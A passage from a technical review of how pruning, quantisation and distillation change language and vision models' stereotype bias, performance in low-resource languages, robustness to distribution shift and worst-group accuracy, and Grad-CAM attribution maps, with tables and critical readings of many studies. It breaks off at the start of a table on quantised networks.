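Researchers met similar problems with older and smaller models. Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness*, compared pruned, quantised and distilled versions of language models such as BERT. One of their measures, from a test called StereoSet, is

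ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS)/50

SS is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence. LMS is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one. If SS stays at 60 while LMS falls from 90 to 70, ICAT drops from 72 to 56, even though the preference for stereotypes hasn't changed.

MiniLMv2, a small distilled model, looked far more biased than BERT on ICAT, scoring 53.9 against BERT's 70.3. But on CrowS-Pairs, another sentence-pair test, it was almost perfectly neutral on gender (50.8) and race (50.7), where BERT scored 57.3 and 62.3. It was less neutral than BERT on religion. Either test alone could have led to a confident but incomplete conclusion about distillation.

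Ramesh and colleagues also trained the models on a more practical task, detecting toxic comments. On this task, distillation did clearly more harm than pruning or quantisation. For comments that mention a particular identity, each model was scored on how well it ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, with 1 being perfect. Distilling BERT into DistilBERT lowered this score from 0.918 to 0.878, while pruning or quantising BERT lowered it by at most 0.003.

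*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that ICAT scores improved after quantisation in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and method, so these results do not support its conclusion that quantisation consistently makes models less fair. The starting score also affects whether one of the larger changes counts as an improvement. After one kind of quantisation, Gemma 7B's CrowS-Pairs score fell from 60.9 to 43.6 in English and from 52.1 to 44.0 in French. The final scores are almost the same, but the English change counts as an improvement because the score moved closer to 50, while the French change counts as a deterioration because the score moved further away.

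Several groups have nonetheless built bias measures into compression itself, including Al Hakim and colleagues' protection of selected weights, Fair-GPTQ and *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026).

### Open-ended answers below four bits

Multiple-choice questions can't show how a model responds when a user builds a stereotype into a request. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, tested this with two sets of prompts. In the first, the model has to continue an article that opens with a stereotype. The second contains requests in eight languages for advice, stories and posts about social groups.

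Ferrara compared Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B with quantised versions of each, and with Bonsai-27B, which another developer trained from the Qwen model to work with 1-bit weights. Two language models, Claude and Gemini, judged whether each answer endorsed the stereotype or rebutted it by challenging, correcting or declining it. The table gives Claude's judgements of the article continuations. Bit counts are the average number of bits actually stored per weight.

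| Model | Bits | Rebutted | Endorsed | Only repeated the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen original | 16 | 85.6% | 7.7% | under 1% |
| Qwen | 4.31 | 85.6% | 9.1% | under 1% |
| Qwen | 2.79 | 60.8% | 7.6% | 26% |
| Qwen | 2.27 | 31.9% | 8.0% | 53% |
| Bonsai, trained from Qwen | 1.13 | 57.2% | 28.1% | at most 6% |
| Gemma original | 16 | 63.4% | 28.2% | under 1% |
| Gemma | 4.01 | 67.8% | 26.7% | under 1% |
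| Gemma | 2.22 | 35.8% | 45.1% | at most 6% |

Bonsai endorsed the stereotype in more than one in four answers, almost four times as often as the Qwen model from which its developer trained it. At full precision, the original Gemma endorsed stereotypes just as often as Bonsai did, so the effect of compression can only be seen by comparing each compressed model with its own original.

Rebuttals and endorsements of stereotypes barely changed down to about 4 bits. At 2.8 bits and below, every version rebutted far fewer stereotypes, though for different reasons. The two smallest Qwen versions often failed to write anything new. For one prompt that attacked parents who belonged to a minority Korean religion, the original Qwen went on to describe the religion's humanist tradition, while Bonsai wrote about how anxious the children were.

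In the eight-language set, Bonsai's rebuttals fell by 11.6 points, but endorsements rose by only 1.8. Instead, it more often carried out the loaded request without stating the stereotype itself. A study that counted only endorsements would have found almost no change. The results do not show which languages are most affected, because each language's prompts concern a different nationality.

Standard safety checks detected little sign of a problem. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of plainly harmful requests, and its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions fell by only 7.7 points. The 2.79-bit version of Qwen passed every check, even though a quarter of its article continuations just repeated the prompt.

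The automatic judges add some uncertainty. Gemma's endorsements rose by 16.9 points when Claude judged the answers and by 5.0 when Gemini did, although the figures for Bonsai were closer (20.4 and 17.4). One person checked 80 answers and found fewer rebuttals than either judge did. Before Ferrara added a rule for repeated prompts, Claude had also counted 134 of them as endorsements, a mistake that would make a model that can no longer write seem bigoted.

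Nominal bit counts are another source of conflicting results. The "3-bit" versions of Qwen and Gemma store 4.31 and 4.01 bits per weight, because the software keeps sensitive parts at higher precision. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, the range where Rath and Maliakkal's 3-bit models probably fall. The results of the two studies may therefore agree better than a comparison by label would show, with bias changing little at 4 bits and behaviour deteriorating somewhere below that.

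### Languages with little training data

For speakers of less-represented languages, the greater risk may be that a compressed model stops working well. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested translation between English and 55 languages. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic metric that is reliable only for comparing systems on the same language pair.

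One 4-bit method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's COMET score for translation into English by 0.3 points from French, 1.5 from Japanese, 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam. A COMET point may not mean the same in each language, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. The gap was much smaller for translation from English, with losses of 0.4 points into French and 2.0 into Malayalam.

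The method, bitsandbytes, uses no calibration text, so a shortage of Malayalam in the calibration data can't be the cause. The pattern fits the previous section's argument that compression does more harm where the original model was already weak. Marie and Fujita found that languages with lower scores generally lost more. Exceptions include Qwen3 8B, whose score for translating into Zulu rose by a point with the same method.

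Larger models usually lost less, whereas Hua and colleagues' bias scores showed no such trend. But even the 70-billion-weight Llama lost 6.2 points when translating from Zulu, compared with 0.9 from Polish. The gaps widened at 2 bits. Qwen3 8B lost about 2 points when translating from English into Japanese or French, and about 17 into Bengali or Malayalam.

Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, found a similar pattern in models with fewer than 4 billion weights. With 3-bit GPTQ, perplexity worsened two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Thomas also trained small corrections for each language. For languages in non-Latin scripts, these reversed 70–83% of the rise in perplexity, but they recovered only 17–28% of the accuracy lost on a knowledge test. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how much practical ability a model has lost or regained in a language.

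Quantisation does not always spare English and harm other languages. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) tested small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models on knowledge questions with ten options each, so guessing would score about 10%. The table shows accuracy before and after 4-bit quantisation.

| Language | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
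| English | 57.3% → 52.4% | 65.5% → 61.2% | 50.3% → 44.9% | 66.0% → 66.2% |
| Russian | 51.4% → 44.7% | 58.5% → 52.9% | 23.6% → 7.5% | 61.2% → 62.8% |
| Arabic | 36.9% → 36.2% | 48.6% → 37.2% | 34.7% → 27.2% | 55.4% → 52.7% |
| Hindi | 49.2% → 44.9% | 56.8% → 52.9% | 1.0% → 0.5% | 3.6% → 1.5% |
| Swahili | 35.9% → 30.4% | 49.2% → 42.0% | 11.1% → 1.2% | 29.9% → 23.0% |
| Yoruba | 13.3% → 14.3% | 23.0% → 18.2% | 16.3% → 5.6% | 3.6% → 2.4% |

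The larger Gemma model lost 11.4 points in Arabic and only 3.9 in Hindi, while the smaller one lost almost nothing in Arabic. The larger Qwen model scored slightly higher in Russian after quantisation. The Qwen models' Hindi results, which Soualhi describes as a collapse, were already far below chance at full precision. Scores that low mean the models usually failed to give a valid option, so the results can't measure how quantisation affected their knowledge of Hindi.

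Raw losses can also mislead when a model starts much closer to chance in one language than in another. The larger Gemma lost similar amounts in English (4.3 points) and Yoruba (4.8 points). But it started 55.5 points above chance in English and only 13.0 in Yoruba, so it lost about 8% of its advantage over guessing in English and 37% in Yoruba.

It is unclear how far calibration text in languages other than English would help. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) quantised Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits with AWQ and found that a multilingual sample gave the lowest average perplexity across ten languages. Marie and Fujita used a different 4-bit method on the same model and found that calibrating on Bengali instead of English changed translation scores by at most 0.2 points. The Bengali sample did help at 2 bits. The two studies also measured success differently, and Thomas's results suggest that lower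 perplexity needn't bring much better performance.

Al Hakim and colleagues found that stereotyping varied little between English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. On a scale from −1 to 1, most BBQ scores changed by less than 0.01, and the largest changes, for Gemma 7B in Spanish and Turkish, were around 0.02 to 0.03. All four languages use the Latin alphabet and have far more written material online than Yoruba, so these results are little reassurance about the languages where quantisation most damages general ability.

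Dialects have received less attention. Ramesh and colleagues tested whether a text classifier treats African American English and standard American English alike, using pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in each dialect. None of the larger studies of quantised chat models described above makes this comparison, though it would suit them well.

The closest evidence from recent models is about accents in speech recognition. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, quantisation widened the gap between accents mainly in the smallest model. In four tests of mid-sized models the gap narrowed, but only because recognition of the best-served accent worsened proportionally more than recognition of the worst-served one. Two 4-bit methods also distributed the extra errors differently across speakers, so a team that changes its quantisation method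 would need to retest accents.

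## Compressed models on data unlike their training data

The clinic example near the start of this report showed that compression costs more overall where the group it harms is more common. A short formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose compression costs group A 0.2 percentage points of accuracy and group B 6 points. If B is a share q of the data, the average loss is

0.2 × (1 − q) + 6 × q = 0.2 + 5.8q

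When B is 5% of the data, the average loss is 0.49 points, which many engineers would accept. Where B is 40% of the data, the same model loses 2.52 points, about five times as much.

An engineer who knows each group's loss and the new mix can do this calculation before deployment. Measuring B's loss is harder, because a test set of 1,000 with the old mix contains only 50 members of B, and a loss of 6 points among them is a difference of three people. The calculation also assumes that each group's loss stays the same in the new place. A worse camera or unfamiliar subject matter can change those losses, and most experiments on compression and distribution shift study this kind of change.

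### Noise, blur and difficult photographs

Hooker and colleagues ran their pruned ImageNet networks on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs. Its degradations include shot noise, which imitates the grain of a photograph taken in low light, and impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with wrong values.

| Images | Original | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity | Fall at 90%, in points | Relative fall at 90% |
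|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 76.68% | 75.02% | 72.60% | 4.08 | 5.3% |
| Brightness | 69.49% | 67.50% | 64.12% | 5.37 | 7.7% |
| Fog | 56.21% | 54.46% | 50.36% | 5.85 | 10.4% |
| Zoom blur | 37.16% | 34.60% | 31.78% | 5.38 | 14.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43% | 42.01% | 32.88% | 12.55 | 27.6% |
| Shot noise | 43.82% | 39.88% | 30.80% | 13.02 | 29.7% |
| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 37.91% | 25.29% | 16.94 | 40.1% |

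The paper's main text lists the largest relative fall as 40.11%, for shot noise, and the smallest as 7.73%, for brightness. Its appendix instead lists the 40% fall for impulse noise and 29.71% for shot noise, which matches the accuracies in the table.

The same percentage-point drop in accuracy is a larger relative drop where the original network was less accurate. In percentage points, pruning to 90% sparsity lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 6.0 points on nine of the twelve corruptions in the appendix, not much more than the 4.1 points on clean photographs. On the other three, which are all kinds of noise, accuracy fell by 12.6 to 16.9 points. The claim that pruning greatly amplifies sensitivity to corruption is therefore supported mainly by the noise results.

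ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that its makers selected because networks tend to misclassify them. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on it fell from 0.89% to 0.36%, a relative fall of about 60% but only a change from roughly 67 correct images to 27. The share of images with the right answer among the network's five best guesses, a more informative measure, fell from 7.56% to 4.47%. Hooker and colleagues did not test their quantised networks on either set.

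Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (*Lost in Pruning*, 2021) measured how much of a network one can prune before its error is more than 0.5 points above the unpruned network's on the same data. The table gives this maximum sparsity for networks pruned by removing their smallest weights. The last column averages over many corruptions of medium severity.

| Network and data | Safe sparsity, ordinary images | Safe sparsity, corrupted images |
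|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

For ResNet-20, the safe sparsity under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise was close to zero, so the trouble again lies mostly with noise.

These falls look large partly because the limit is so tight. Liebenwein and colleagues measured how much more error pruning added on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. For ResNet-20, the difference reached only about 2 percentage points when they removed individual weights and 3 when they removed whole filters. Accuracy changes slowly over a wide range of sparsities, so a small extra error can greatly change the sparsity at which a network crosses the limit.

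Adding nine of the corruptions to the training images made the pruned networks more stable. But safe sparsity on some of the remaining corruptions was still much lower than on ordinary images, even though both sets of corruptions came from the same four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). Liebenwein and colleagues advise engineers not to prune at all if unexpected shifts may occur. That seems too strict for a system that can tolerate a couple of points of extra error, but sensible for one that relies on noisy sensors.

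### Pruning methods that make networks more robust

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that the poor results came from the choice of pruning method. They applied six methods to five networks at sparsities from 50% to 95% and compared accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption.

| Method | Procedure | Accuracy on corrupted images, against the unpruned network |
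|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train fully, prune once, train a little more | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | Prune in steps during training | Lower, especially at high sparsity |
| Weight rewinding | Train fully, prune, return the surviving weights to their values from early in training, train fully again, repeat | Moderately higher |
| Learning-rate rewinding | The same, but keep the trained weights and restart only the schedule of step sizes | Moderately higher |
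| Edge-popup | Leave the weights at their random starting values and search for the ones to keep | Clearly higher |
| Biprop | The same search, with weights that take only two values | Clearly higher |

Hooker and colleagues used gradual magnitude pruning, so the two studies agree about that method. On ordinary images, the rewinding methods also matched or slightly exceeded the unpruned network's accuracy, while edge-popup and biprop sometimes scored slightly below it.

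The size of the starting network mattered most for edge-popup and biprop at high sparsity, where larger networks kept more of the gain. Smaller networks still gained something, so a large starting network is not required.

Diffenderfer and colleagues say it is still unclear why only some methods work. They ruled out two-valued weights as the whole explanation, because edge-popup also improved robustness with full-precision weights. Extra training may account for some of the benefit of rewinding, since rewound networks go through full training several times and unpruned ones only once. It can't explain the benefit of edge-popup, which never trains the weights.

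Their theory doesn't settle the question either. It proves that a random network twice as deep as a trained one, and sufficiently wide, very probably contains a two-valued subnetwork whose outputs are close to the trained network's. If the trained network is robust, so is the subnetwork. But this guarantees at best that a subnetwork of a larger network will match the trained one, and the experiments found pruned networks that outperformed their originals.

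The choice of method also can't explain all of the disagreement with Liebenwein and colleagues. After each round of pruning, they kept the trained weights and repeated the full original training schedule. This is learning-rate rewinding, one of the methods that helped in the later study. Model size doesn't explain the disagreement either, because VGG-16 and the Wide ResNet are both large and only VGG-16 lost much of its safe sparsity.

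A more likely reason for the different results is that the two papers measured robustness differently. Diffenderfer and colleagues averaged accuracy over all corruptions, whereas Liebenwein and colleagues checked whether the loss of accuracy on each corruption stayed within 0.5 points. A pruned network that gains three points on blur and loses one on noise would count as more robust under the average but over-pruned under the 0.5-point limit.

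Pruning also worked well in combination with training on altered images. A Wide ResNet at 96% sparsity, trained with a mixture of alterations, scored 91.24% on CIFAR-10-C, over two percentage points more than a smaller unpruned network with the same kind of training. This is good evidence that a network can be both very sparse and robust to corruption. However, all of the evidence comes from small, artificially corrupted images in 10 or 100 classes.

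### A change of camera

In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) tested a more natural kind of shift, using photographs of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. They trained each network on one source and tested it on the other two. The table shows averages over the possible combinations.

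| Network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy on the training source | Accuracy on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.57 | 92.62% | 76.64% |
| ResNet-50, pruned | 11.19 | 89.29% | 61.79% |
| ResNet-18, distilled from ResNet-50 | 11.19 | 93.16% | 68.58% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.19 | 91.02% | 68.76% |
| ResNet-18, pruned | 4.51 | 88.26% | 66.24% |
| ResNet-50, pruned further | 4.51 | 80.20% | 25.22% |

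Removing about half of ResNet-50's weights lowered its accuracy by 3.3 points on photographs like its training data and by 14.9 points on photographs unlike it. Quantisation to 8 bits did far less harm. Across five networks trained on the Amazon photographs, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points on Amazon itself and 1.2 points on the other two sources, so the change of camera did not increase the loss. Quantisation to 8 bits also saves three-quarters of the memory, compared with half for the pruned network. Shen and colleagues did not test 4-bit networks.

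The distilled student beat its teacher on the training source but scored 8 points below it on the other sources. A ResNet-18 trained without distillation matched the student on those sources, so the loss seems to come from the student's size, as in the worst-group experiments of Cheng and colleagues. Distillation improved accuracy by about two points on photographs from the training source, but not on photographs from new cameras.

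Shen and colleagues recommend pruning a small network instead of a large one to reach a given size. When both were pruned to 4.51 million weights, ResNet-18 kept 66.24% accuracy on new sources, while ResNet-152 kept only 20.06%. ResNet-18 lost 60% of its weights to reach that size, and ResNet-152 lost 92%. This result can still fit with the finding that large starting networks help, because a larger network has more weights left when both are pruned to the same sparsity.

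Retraining may have made this worse. All the original networks were first trained on the large ImageNet dataset, and heavy pruning probably destroys much of what they learned from it. Retraining on a few thousand office photographs from one source can restore accuracy on that source, but those photographs contain little information about how objects look elsewhere. The distilled students had an advantage because each began as a small network with its own ImageNet training intact.

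The individual figures are noisy. An unpruned ResNet-101 trained on SLR photographs scored 24.35% on Amazon photographs, while a pruned version of the same model with 45% fewer weights scored 55.80%. The 31-point gap is more likely to come from one bad training run than from a benefit of pruning.

### Quantised models in new conditions

More recent studies mostly find that compressing to 8 bits is safe, but their results for 4 bits are less favourable. *LoopQ* (2026) tested four models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When the researchers changed the robots' surroundings, ordinary 8-bit weights were safe for all four models, and ordinary 4-bit weights were safe for the three that produce continuous movements. Task success for the fourth, UniVLA, fell by 1.5 to 4.3 points at 4 bits.

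Two quantisation methods designed for such models did worse than simple rounding, losing 2.3 to 4.9 points at 4 bits. These losses were absent or smaller on the usual benchmark, which has no such changes, and appeared mainly from the third difficulty level of the new test upwards. Calibration did not improve robustness over simple rounding.

*LoopQ* reports that the same unquantised model, run on two different pieces of software, scored equally on the usual benchmark but differently under shift. A team that ran the original model on one and the quantised model on the other would have wrongly attributed the whole difference to quantisation.

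*Recti-Q* (2026), a study of vision models for robots, also found that quantised models could lose robustness even when their ordinary accuracy held up. It proposes a correction that engineers can add without retraining the quantised network.

Quantising models that match images with text can raise or lower their accuracy on shifted data, depending on the kind of shift. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, applied 16 quantisation methods to ten such models, including several versions of CLIP. Among 8-bit versions that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary images, accuracy under noise, blur and changes of brightness or contrast rose by an average of 8.9% in relative terms. Accuracy on sketches, artistic renderings and naturally difficult photographs fell slightly. This comparison excludes versions that quantisation damaged more, so its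 results describe only successful quantisation and don't indicate what an engineer should expect from any given method.

Their explanation starts from the fact that rounding adds errors of similar size to strong and weak signals. They split each model's internal description of an image into components, ordered by how much each varies between images, and compared signal with rounding error:

10 × log₁₀(signal variance / error variance)

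If the error variance is 1, a component with variance 100 scores 20 decibels, while one with variance 1 scores 0 because the error is as large as the signal. Weak components tend to carry fine detail, and strong ones overall shape. Losing detail may help with a noisy photograph, where much of the detail is noise, but hurt with a sketch, where a few lines distinguish similar objects. Bouguerra and colleagues found that accuracy based on the weak components fell while accuracy based on the strongest ones rose, which supports this account.

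The result for noise is the opposite of the result for pruned ResNet-50. The models, data and compression all differ, so we can't attribute the contrast to quantisation, but it is a good reason not to assume that findings about how pruned models handle noise also apply to quantised models.

A shift can also come from the calibration data, the sample used to set the quantisation grid. In *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the test images the same and changed the calibration sample, either by adding images of pure noise or by drawing half of the sample from one class. Average accuracy changed little, but accuracy on some classes changed much more. Giving a class more calibration images did not reliably improve its accuracy, so an engineer can't protect a group simply by adding more of its members to the sample.

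On CIFAR-10 at 4 bits, a more sophisticated rounding method called AdaRound raised average accuracy from 88.0% to 89.8% but lowered accuracy on one class from 94.2% to 91.3%, a difference of about 29 of its 1,000 test images. The ImageNet figures in the same study are weaker evidence because each class has only 50 test images, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points.

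### Misleading cues and the worst-off group

Some models do badly on new data because they rely on a cue that happened to go with the right answer in training, such as snow behind a wolf. Researchers call this a spurious correlation. They usually test for it by dividing the data into groups g = (y, a), where y is the true label and a the misleading cue. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, gives the most common measure as worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group:

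min over g of (correct answers in g / examples in g)

If the examples within each group stay similar, average accuracy also can't fall below accuracy on the worst group, however the proportions of the groups change.

In *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024) measured worst-group accuracy for the language model BERT under 18 compression settings. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The cue is a negation word such as "never", and 76% of the training examples with one are contradictions. In CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is a mention of an identity such as "Muslim" or "female". In SCOTUS, it decides which area of law a US Supreme Court opinion concerns. Each table cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, over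 five runs.

| Version of BERT | MultiNLI | CivilComments | SCOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6% / 64.1% | 93.0% / 52.2% | 82.6% / 50.4% |
| DistilBERT (distilled) | 80.1% / 58.4% | 92.9% / 50.4% | 81.0% / 46.4% |
| BERT-Tiny (distilled) | 64.9% / 19.3% | 92.0% / 54.3% | 63.0% / 0% |
| 80% structured pruning | 78.8% / 52.6% | 92.8% / 52.9% | 79.9% / 33.3% |
| 8-bit PTQ, dynamic | 76.7% / 58.5% | 92.5% / 37.0% | 72.4% / 3.3% |
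| 8-bit PTQ, static | 78.0% / 57.6% | 92.4% / 35.2% | 75.3% / 16.4% |
| 8-bit QAT | 79.4% / 57.3% | 92.5% / 60.2% | 80.2% / 43.2% |

On MultiNLI, most compressed models lost more accuracy on the worst group than on average. The loss depended heavily on how much the model was compressed. When Gee and colleagues removed individual weights instead of whole parts of the network, worst-group accuracy was 67.3% at 40% sparsity and 63.1% at 60%, close to the uncompressed model's 64.1%. At 80% sparsity it dropped to 40.3%, while average accuracy fell by 8 points.

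On CivilComments, the three 8-bit versions had nearly the same average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 60.2%. An engineer comparing only average accuracy would have no reason to choose the version that scored 60.2%.

Most other compressed versions did better than the original on the worst group in CivilComments. Gee and colleagues suggest that BERT overfits this data set and that smaller models generalise better. A simpler possibility is that compression made the models slightly more likely to label comments toxic. The worst group must consist of toxic comments, since neutral ones are 89% of the test set and average accuracy is 93%. The compressed models would then do better on that group and make a few more mistakes on neutral comments. If so, adjusting the original model's decision threshold might achieve as much as compression.

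The SCOTUS results deserve little weight because some groups have only three to six test opinions, so a single answer can move worst-group accuracy by up to a third. On MultiNLI, a public distilled model, TinyBERT, beat the original model on the worst group with 72.7% accuracy, but Gee and colleagues reached only 54.0% when they tried to reproduce it. They suspect that the public version had already been trained on MultiNLI, which likely explains its higher score.

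The MultiNLI results agree with earlier work on model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that larger pre-trained models consistently had better worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI and on a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. When trained from scratch, larger models did no worse than smaller ones but were not consistently better, so some of what a compressed model loses may be knowledge from pre-training.

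Bouguerra and colleagues tested how misleading backgrounds affect quantised CLIP-type models, using photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. They measured the relative drop in accuracy, (A_N − A_C) / A_N, where A_N is the accuracy on photographs with usual surroundings and A_C is the accuracy on those with unusual ones. The table shows how many percentage points this drop grew by after quantisation. All versions had 8-bit activations.

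| Method | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple PTQ | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| QAT | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| QAT after rotating the activations | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Rotation mixes the activations so that none is extremely large, which allows a finer grid. With rotation, the changes at 8 and 6 bits were not statistically significant.

Bouguerra and colleagues conclude that quantised models rely more on backgrounds, but their first measure, like the relative gap that Good and colleagues used, also rises when accuracy falls by the same number of points everywhere. If quantisation lowered accuracies of 80% and 60% by 8 points each, the measure would rise by 2.8 points, about as much as the table shows for simple PTQ at 8 bits. Their second measure, the difference between the two relative losses, has the same weakness. The comparison between methods is more useful,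 and rotation does better at every precision.

This study comes closest to varying compression, subgroup and shift together, with several precisions, two subsets of animal photographs and a range of shifted data sets. But the subsets are not groups of people, and the study does not break down its results on sketches and corrupted images by subset. None of the other experiments above varies all three together either. That would require measuring each group's accuracy before and after compression, on both the old data and the new. Without those measurements, the opening calculation could greatly underestimate the average loss. If the new conditions doubled group B's loss from 6 points to 12, the average loss with B at 40% of the data would be 4.92 points instead of 2.52.

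## Attribution maps before and after compression

Bouguerra and colleagues could only infer from accuracy whether quantised models relied more on backgrounds. Attribution maps can show this more directly. Several studies have found that compressing an image classifier changes its attribution maps, even when its answers stay correct. Others have found that pruning leaves explanations intact or makes them clearer. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers measured and how long they retrained the networks.

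### How Grad-CAM draws a map

Most of these studies use Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks. Such a network slides small filters over the picture. Each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing where the filter responded. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, the grid may be only 7 × 7. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps into a single map for a chosen class c:

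α_k = (1/HW) Σ_ij ∂z_c/∂F^k_ij

map = ReLU( Σ_k α_k F^k )

Here F^k is the k-th feature map, H and W are the height and width of the grid, and z_c is the network's raw score for the class. The weight α_k is the rate at which the class score rises as feature map k gets stronger, averaged over all positions. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds up the results. The ReLU function then replaces negative totals with zero, which leaves only the evidence for the class, and the software stretches the grid to the size of the photograph.

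In this invented example, the class is "bicycle" and the grid has four positions. One feature map responds to wheels and the other to sky.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Weight in original | Weight after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel feature map | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sky feature map | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM, original | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | | |
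| Grad-CAM, compressed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | | |

In networks such as ResNet-50, which average each feature map and then apply one final layer, the class score is the sum of all the weighted entries plus a constant. Without the constant, the score here is 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.8 for the original network and 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.8 for the compressed one. Both networks give "bicycle" the same score, but the compressed network's map is brightest on the sky.

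### Maps that drift off the object

In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) found changes of this kind in real networks. They trained VGG16, an older convolutional network, to name the objects in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and compressed it in three ways. They then compared each network's Grad-CAM maps with outlines of the objects in 1,449 photographs, counting only the cases that the network classified correctly.

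The overlap score in the table is the percentage chance that a random pixel inside the object has a higher value on the map than a random pixel outside it. A map with no relation to the object would score 50. The last column shows the overlap score when training also included a matching term, explained below.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Mean average precision | Overlap with object | Brightest point on object | Overlap with matching |
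|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.22 | 91.83 | 88.79 | 80.21% | – |
| Distilled | 0.29 | 76.91 | 78.74 | 67.26% | 88.06 |
| Structured pruning, 70% of channels | 3.27 | 83.76 | 79.98 | 75.29% | 88.34 |
| Unstructured pruning, 97% of weights | 0.53 | 87.42 | 84.13 | 75.43% | 88.45 |

Counting only correct answers may understate the damage, because the photographs a weaker network gets right are probably the easier ones. But this table can't support the paper's further claim that compression can destroy explanations even when performance matches the original's, because every compressed network was less accurate.

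The distilled students also started from random weights and had only 5,717 photographs to learn from, while the original network started from weights trained on ImageNet. Even a student with half the original's channels in each layer scored only 82.53 on overlap. Some of the fall may therefore come from the missing ImageNet training rather than from distillation or small size.

A smaller experiment on ImageNet is better evidence. Pruning 60% of VGG16's weights left its accuracy almost unchanged (73.37% before and 73.31% after) but lowered the overlap score from 81.64 to 76.01. The brightest point still fell on the object 91.21% of the time, compared with 91.90% before pruning. The overlap score takes every pixel into account, so the change was probably in the fainter parts of the map, where a user might not notice it.

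To keep the maps in place, Park and colleagues added a second term to the loss while training the compressed network:

total loss = prediction loss + β Σ_j ‖ M_s^(j)/‖M_s^(j)‖ − M_t^(j)/‖M_t^(j)‖ ‖

M_t^(j) and M_s^(j) are the maps of the original and the compressed network at layer j, and β sets the weight of the matching term. The experiments matched only the last convolutional layer. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall brightness, so only the pattern matters. The version in the table also drops a random selection of feature maps from the sum at each step, which makes it harder for the compressed network to copy a single map superficially.

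Matching raised the distilled network's overlap from 78.74 to 88.06, close to the original's 88.79, and its mean average precision from 76.91 to 80.86. The cosine similarity between its maps and the original's, which is 1 for identical patterns, rose from 0.563 to 0.842. This last gain is the least surprising because the training directly rewarded high similarity. For two maps of length 1, the distance in the loss equals √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity), which falls as similarity rises. The overlap score is a more independent check because the loss doesn't use the outlines.

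A network could learn to produce the right Grad-CAM map while relying on other evidence, so Park and colleagues tested three attribution methods that were not used in training. Distillation lowered the overlap score for all three, and matching recovered about three-quarters of the loss for two of them. For the third, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), matching recovered only half the loss, raising the score from 79.60 to 82.46, compared with 85.29 for the original network. This suggests that matching preserved some of how the original network makes its predictions, but a team using it should check the result with an attribution method not used in training.

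### Quantised networks

In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) tested quantisation, which Park and colleagues did not. They trained five networks to tell pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles, then rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits without retraining. They used Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a picture, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to work out which parts mattered.

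The first two columns of results give the correlation between the original network's maps and the quantised network's. The last column gives the overlap between the top 20% of pixels in each pair of LIME maps, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

| Network | Grad-CAM correlation, 8 / 4 bits | LIME correlation, 8 / 4 bits | LIME top-20% overlap, 8 / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
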